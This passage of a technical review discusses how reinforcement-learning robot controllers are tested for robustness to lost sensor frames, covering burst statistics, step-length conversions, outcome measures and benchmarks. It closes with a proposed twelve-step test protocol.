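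Training controllers without faults and then testing them with faults produces the most dramatic graphs, such as the collapse near 67% that Hu and colleagues found. These tests show that ordinary training is not enough, but they are a poor way to compare methods, because almost any method trained with lost frames has an advantage over one trained without them. A fairer baseline is an ordinary method trained with the same faults.

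*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a set of more than 60 simulated tasks for testing robustness, distinguishes "in-training" tests, which have disturbances in both training and testing, from "post-training" tests, which have them only in testing. In its tests on HalfCheetah, a PPO policy's return fell quickly as random noise in the readings increased, particularly if the policy had trained without noise. But one of the paper's experiments with noisy rewards uses "post-training" for the opposite case, with noise in training but not in testing. Because the label is ambiguous, papers should state which faults were present in each phase.

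Dulac-Arnold and colleagues did not separate training from testing, reasoning that a real system has no separate test phase. This makes sense for a controller that keeps learning, but most policies in the experiments on lost frames stop learning before the test and must handle any later fault without further learning.

### From drop rate to time

The drop rate is measured per control step, and the length of a step varies from robot to robot. The standard MuJoCo robots are in Gymnasium, a software library maintained by the Farama Foundation. Its *Hopper* page gives a default step of 8 milliseconds, and its *Half Cheetah* page gives 50 milliseconds. The table converts the mean drop span under independent loss into time.

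| Drop rate | Mean drop span | In Hopper | In HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 step | 8 ms | 50 ms |
| 80% | 4 steps | 32 ms | 200 ms |
| 90% | 9 steps | 72 ms | 450 ms |
| 95% | 19 steps | 152 ms | 950 ms |

At a drop rate of 90%, the Hopper policy receives an average of 12.5 frames per second, while the HalfCheetah policy receives two. A drop rate of only 59% would make HalfCheetah's readings as old, on average, as Hopper's are at 90%.

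Step length may partly explain why DeFog did worse on HalfCheetah's expert data than on Walker2d's. Walker2d has steps of 8 milliseconds, so at a drop rate of 80%, where DeFog still did well, the mean drop span was 32 milliseconds. On HalfCheetah, the mean span was already 50 milliseconds at a drop rate of 50%. Step length can't be the whole explanation, because the delay-trained rival had the same step length on HalfCheetah and did better than DeFog.

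Real Wi-Fi delays can last up to a second, which is 125 steps in Hopper and 20 in HalfCheetah. At a 90% drop rate with independent losses, a 1,000-step HalfCheetah episode contains about 12 outages of at least one second. In Hopper, such an outage would occur about once in 6,000 episodes. Even the harshest setting in a typical sweep therefore almost never tests how a Hopper policy handles a one-second outage.

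Drops can also last longer in one test than in another on the same robot, even at the same drop rate, because users can change the step length. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* recommends steps of 10 to 100 milliseconds. Over that range, a 90% drop rate gives a mean drop span of 90 to 900 milliseconds.

How much a delay matters also depends on how fast the machine drifts. When a weight on top of a light rod 1.25 metres long, about the height of Hopper's torso, falls freely from near balance, its tilt grows by about a fifth in 72 milliseconds, but to 3.5 times its initial size in 450 milliseconds. A balloon can drift for far longer without trouble.

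### From drop rate to outage length

Outages can differ in average length even when the average drop rate is the same. One of the burst patterns that Hu and colleagues used for training drops 67% of frames. The chance of losing a frame is 20% if the previous one arrived and 90% if it was lost. Outages in this pattern last ten steps on average, compared with three for independent losses at the same drop rate.

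| | Independent losses | Bursts |
|---|---|---|
| Drop rate | 67% | 67% |
| Mean outage | 3 steps | 10 steps |
| Mean drop span | 2 steps | 6.7 steps |
| Outages of 20 steps or more per 1,000-step episode | 0.1 | 9 |

Hu and colleagues averaged over ten test episodes. That many episodes would contain about one of these long outages if losses were independent, and about 90 if losses came in bursts.

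The difference is even larger at realistic drop rates. *AgentComm-Bench* puts the range for wireless links between robots at 5% to 30%. With independent losses at 30%, the mean drop span is 0.43 steps, and an outage of ten steps or more occurs about once in 240 episodes. If the losses instead come in bursts that average ten steps, there are about 11 such outages per episode. A test with realistic but independent losses would make almost any policy look robust. Yet studies of remote reinforcement learning typically assume independent losses, according to Talli and colleagues.

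Studies usually test evenly spaced drop rates, which also concentrates the tests on easy cases. Yotsufuji and colleagues tested ten evenly spaced rates from 0 to 90%, and at six of them the mean drop span is one step or less. Drop rates of 0, 50%, 67%, 80%, 89% and 94% would instead give mean spans of 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps.

### Flicker in the 2026 PPO study

Converting steps to time also changes what we can conclude from the experiments by Vogt-Lowell and colleagues. At each step, a working group of sensors fails with probability 55%, and a failed group recovers with probability 90%. The mean outage is therefore 1.1 steps, which is only 9 milliseconds on Hopper and Walker2d and 56 milliseconds on HalfCheetah and Ant.

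The correlation between a group's status at one step and at the next is

1 − 0.55 − 0.90 = −0.45.

It would be zero for independent failures and positive for failures that persist. Each group is down 38% of the time. If failures were independent, outages with that downtime would last 1.6 steps on average, and 14% would last three steps or more. The outages in this study are shorter, and only 1% of them last three steps or more.

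These figures are calculated from the published parameters, not measured from the simulated outages. If the parameters match the code, the experiments test how policies handle flickering sensors, not long outages.

The failure model can produce long outages. With a failure probability of 6.1% and a recovery probability of 10%, the groups would still be down 38% of the time, but outages would last ten steps on average and the correlation would be +0.84. Longer outages could change the ranking of the networks. Training used segments of 16 steps, and about 19% of these outages would outlast a segment.

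Vogt-Lowell and colleagues criticise an earlier comparison of networks for using simplistic masks, such as permanently removing the speed readings. Permanent removal is a poor model of a loose connection, but it tests whether a policy can manage without a reading for more than a step or two.

### Tasks that hide the damage

Even a severe fault reveals little if the task doesn't depend on the missing information. In one task from *AgentComm-Bench*, four agents look for objects in a small grid and share what they find. They scored 95.8 out of 100 for accuracy without any messages, so packet loss did no harm. The score fell to 14.0 when they used messages that were badly out of date or contained false detections. A test that only dropped messages would have missed this failure.

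In the navigation task, agents find out where to go only from messages. They reached 96.7% of their waypoints with all messages and 3.6% with none, a gap large enough to show the effect of lost messages. The agents follow fixed rules, so these results are useful for designing tests but provide little evidence about learned policies.

For a robot, the equivalent check is a blind run, in which the policy receives only the first frame. If a blind policy performs nearly as well as one with all its readings, the task can't separate good methods from bad ones. A blind run would have exposed this weakness in the drawer-closing task, which robots completed just as well with old images as with new ones.

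### Lost commands and worst cases

A system that passes a test with lost readings may still fail when commands are lost at the same rate. Zacchia Lun and colleagues describe an earlier result that, over the same kind of link, it may be possible to estimate a remote machine's state but not to control it. An estimator knows whether a reading has arrived before using it, whereas a controller has to choose a command before knowing whether it will get through.

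Random tests are unlikely to include the worst fault. Zacchia Lun and colleagues simulated a pendulum with 2,000 sequences of lost commands. Only one sequence contained a run of 16 losses, and it reversed the ranking of two controllers. A random test of 100 of these sequences would have had a 5% chance of including it.

A designer can deliberately search for cases that make a controller fail. Gu and colleagues had a large language model choose false readings for a simulated Ant robot. The model received the robot's state and reward, and its changes did more damage than random noise from the same range. But it was told to change the state only "slightly" and was not trained to find the most damaging change, so the worst false readings of that size would do at least as much damage as the test showed.

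The search is simpler for lost frames because a tester chooses only when the outage starts and how long it lasts. A tester can start outages of the same length at many points in a robot's stride and find the point at which it falls most often. These tests also give the probability of a fall for each outage length, which a sweep over drop rates doesn't provide. A tester can combine these probabilities with a record of how often a link fails and for how long to estimate how often the robot would fall when controlled over that link, provided it recovers between outages.

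### What to measure

Robots that behave very differently can have the same mean return. At each step in Hopper, the robot earns 1 point for staying upright, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for effort. A robot that stands still for all 1,000 steps earns about 1,000. A robot that hops at 2.5 metres per second and falls after 286 steps, or 2.3 seconds, also earns about 1,000, though most owners would consider it much worse.

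In HalfCheetah, a fall does not even end the episode, so a tester has to detect falls from the angle of the body.

Suppose two policies each run for 100 Hopper episodes with lost frames. Policy A earns 3,500 in each of 95 episodes but falls early in the other five and earns only 200 in each. Policy B earns 3,200 in every episode.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 3,335 | 3,200 |
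| Median return | 3,500 | 3,200 |
| Mean of the middle half | 3,500 | 3,200 |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 200 | 3,200 |
| Falls | 5 | 0 |

Policy A scores best on all the measures that studies of lost frames usually report. The mean of the worst 5% is an example of *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure from finance. Gu and colleagues mention CVaR as an alternative but mainly report average reward. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues report medians but also plot the full distribution of returns, which shows the very poor episodes.

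Another common measure is the percentage of normal performance that a policy loses. *AgentComm-Bench* calculates it as

(score without faults − score with faults) / score without faults.

By this measure, the agents that never communicate are perfectly robust, because they have nothing to lose. The absolute scores are needed as well.

Recovery time can give a warning before a robot fails. The table again uses the a = 1.2 machine with a held reading, but now the motor can deliver at most 1.2 and the readings eventually resume.

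| Missing readings | Distance from target when readings return | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 4 |
| 3 | 4.37 | 8 |
| 4 | 6.44 | Never |

A test that counted only failures would reveal no difference between one, two and three missing readings, but the recovery times show that the machine is approaching its limit.

Some failures, such as excessive force or speed, show up in neither the return nor the number of falls. Robust Gymnasium includes nine tasks that record violations of safety limits as a separate cost.

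### How many policies and episodes

A short test without falls is weak evidence that a policy rarely falls. If a policy completes ten independent episodes without falling, its true fall rate could still be as high as 26% per episode, at the 95% confidence level. This upper limit drops to 3% after 100 episodes without a fall and to 1% after about 300.

Running more episodes does not make up for having few training runs, because reinforcement learning can produce quite different policies from the same settings, depending on the random seed. If a study runs 100 episodes in total across eight trained policies, and half of the variance in return comes from differences between policies, the standard error of the mean is 2.6 times as large as it would be if the episodes were independent. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues pooled the episodes from their eight seeds and calculated confidence intervals by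 resampling the results. If they resampled individual episodes rather than whole training runs, the intervals are probably too narrow.

### What recent benchmarks include

| Benchmark | Lost readings | Bursts | Wrong values | Commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suite by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues | Single sensors drop to zero | Outages of fixed length | Stuck and noisy sensors | Late |
| Gu and colleagues | Not among the listed modes | Not among the listed modes | Random noise and chosen false values | Altered by noise or an adversary |
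| *AgentComm-Bench* | Whole messages | In an additional test | Old and conflicting data | Waypoint messages can be lost |

Robust Gymnasium covers by far the most tasks, but its standard settings don't test the main problem in remote control. It defines a disturbed reading as a function of the current state. A held reading depends on an earlier state, and a burst depends on whether the previous frame was lost, so simulating either one requires a component with memory. Users can write one, since the software is modular and lets them choose when disturbances occur. In the published examples, intermittent disturbances occur every 50, 100 or 500 steps, which is closer to occasional interference than to an outage.

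*AgentComm-Bench* has the most suitable faults, but it runs on a 20-by-20 grid with no physics, so it can't test whether those faults make a robot fall. The older suite by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues combines realistic sensor faults with simulated robots, but it has no setting for the loss of whole frames.

### A test protocol

A designer could combine the useful parts of these tests as follows.

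1. Publish the step length in milliseconds and a list of the lost frames in every episode. Readers can then calculate outage lengths themselves. Summaries can be wrong: Talli and colleagues, for example, appear to have swapped the formulas for the average lengths of good and bad periods.
2. Use the same lists of lost frames for every policy. Otherwise, one policy may look worse only because it happened to face a long outage.
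3. Include runs with complete readings and blind runs. These show how much a policy gives up in normal operation and whether the task needs readings at all.
4. Remove all readings once per episode, for 0.1, 0.3, 1 or 3 seconds, starting at 20 or more different points in the robot's movement. This measures directly how long an outage the robot can survive.
5. Test independent and bursty losses at the same drop rates, and include at least one pattern that was absent from training. A policy may have adapted to the statistics of its training faults, and the real link will have different ones.
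6. Push the robot during some of the outages. An undisturbed simulated robot is too easy to predict during a gap.
7. Disable each sensor for the rest of the episode, then each group of sensors that shares a cable or power supply. Report the worst result, because an average over many sensors can hide one disastrous case.
8. Freeze each sensor or add a constant error, first with a warning to the policy and then without one. The difference shows how much the policy depends on someone else detecting the fault.
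9. Drop commands alone, then commands and readings together, and state what the motor does when no command arrives. Repeating the last command and applying zero can lead to opposite conclusions.
10. Report the mean return, the mean of the worst 5% of episodes, falls per hour of operation, violations of safety limits and recovery time. A policy can do well on any one of these and badly on another.
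11. Train at least ten policies with each method and test each one for 300 episodes in the most important conditions. Calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole policies, so that they include the luck of training.
12. Repeat the main comparison in a second simulator. *Can we hop in general?* (2024) tested four learning algorithms on different versions of Hopper and found that conclusions from one version did not carry over to the others, even though all of them simulate what is nominally the same one-legged robot.
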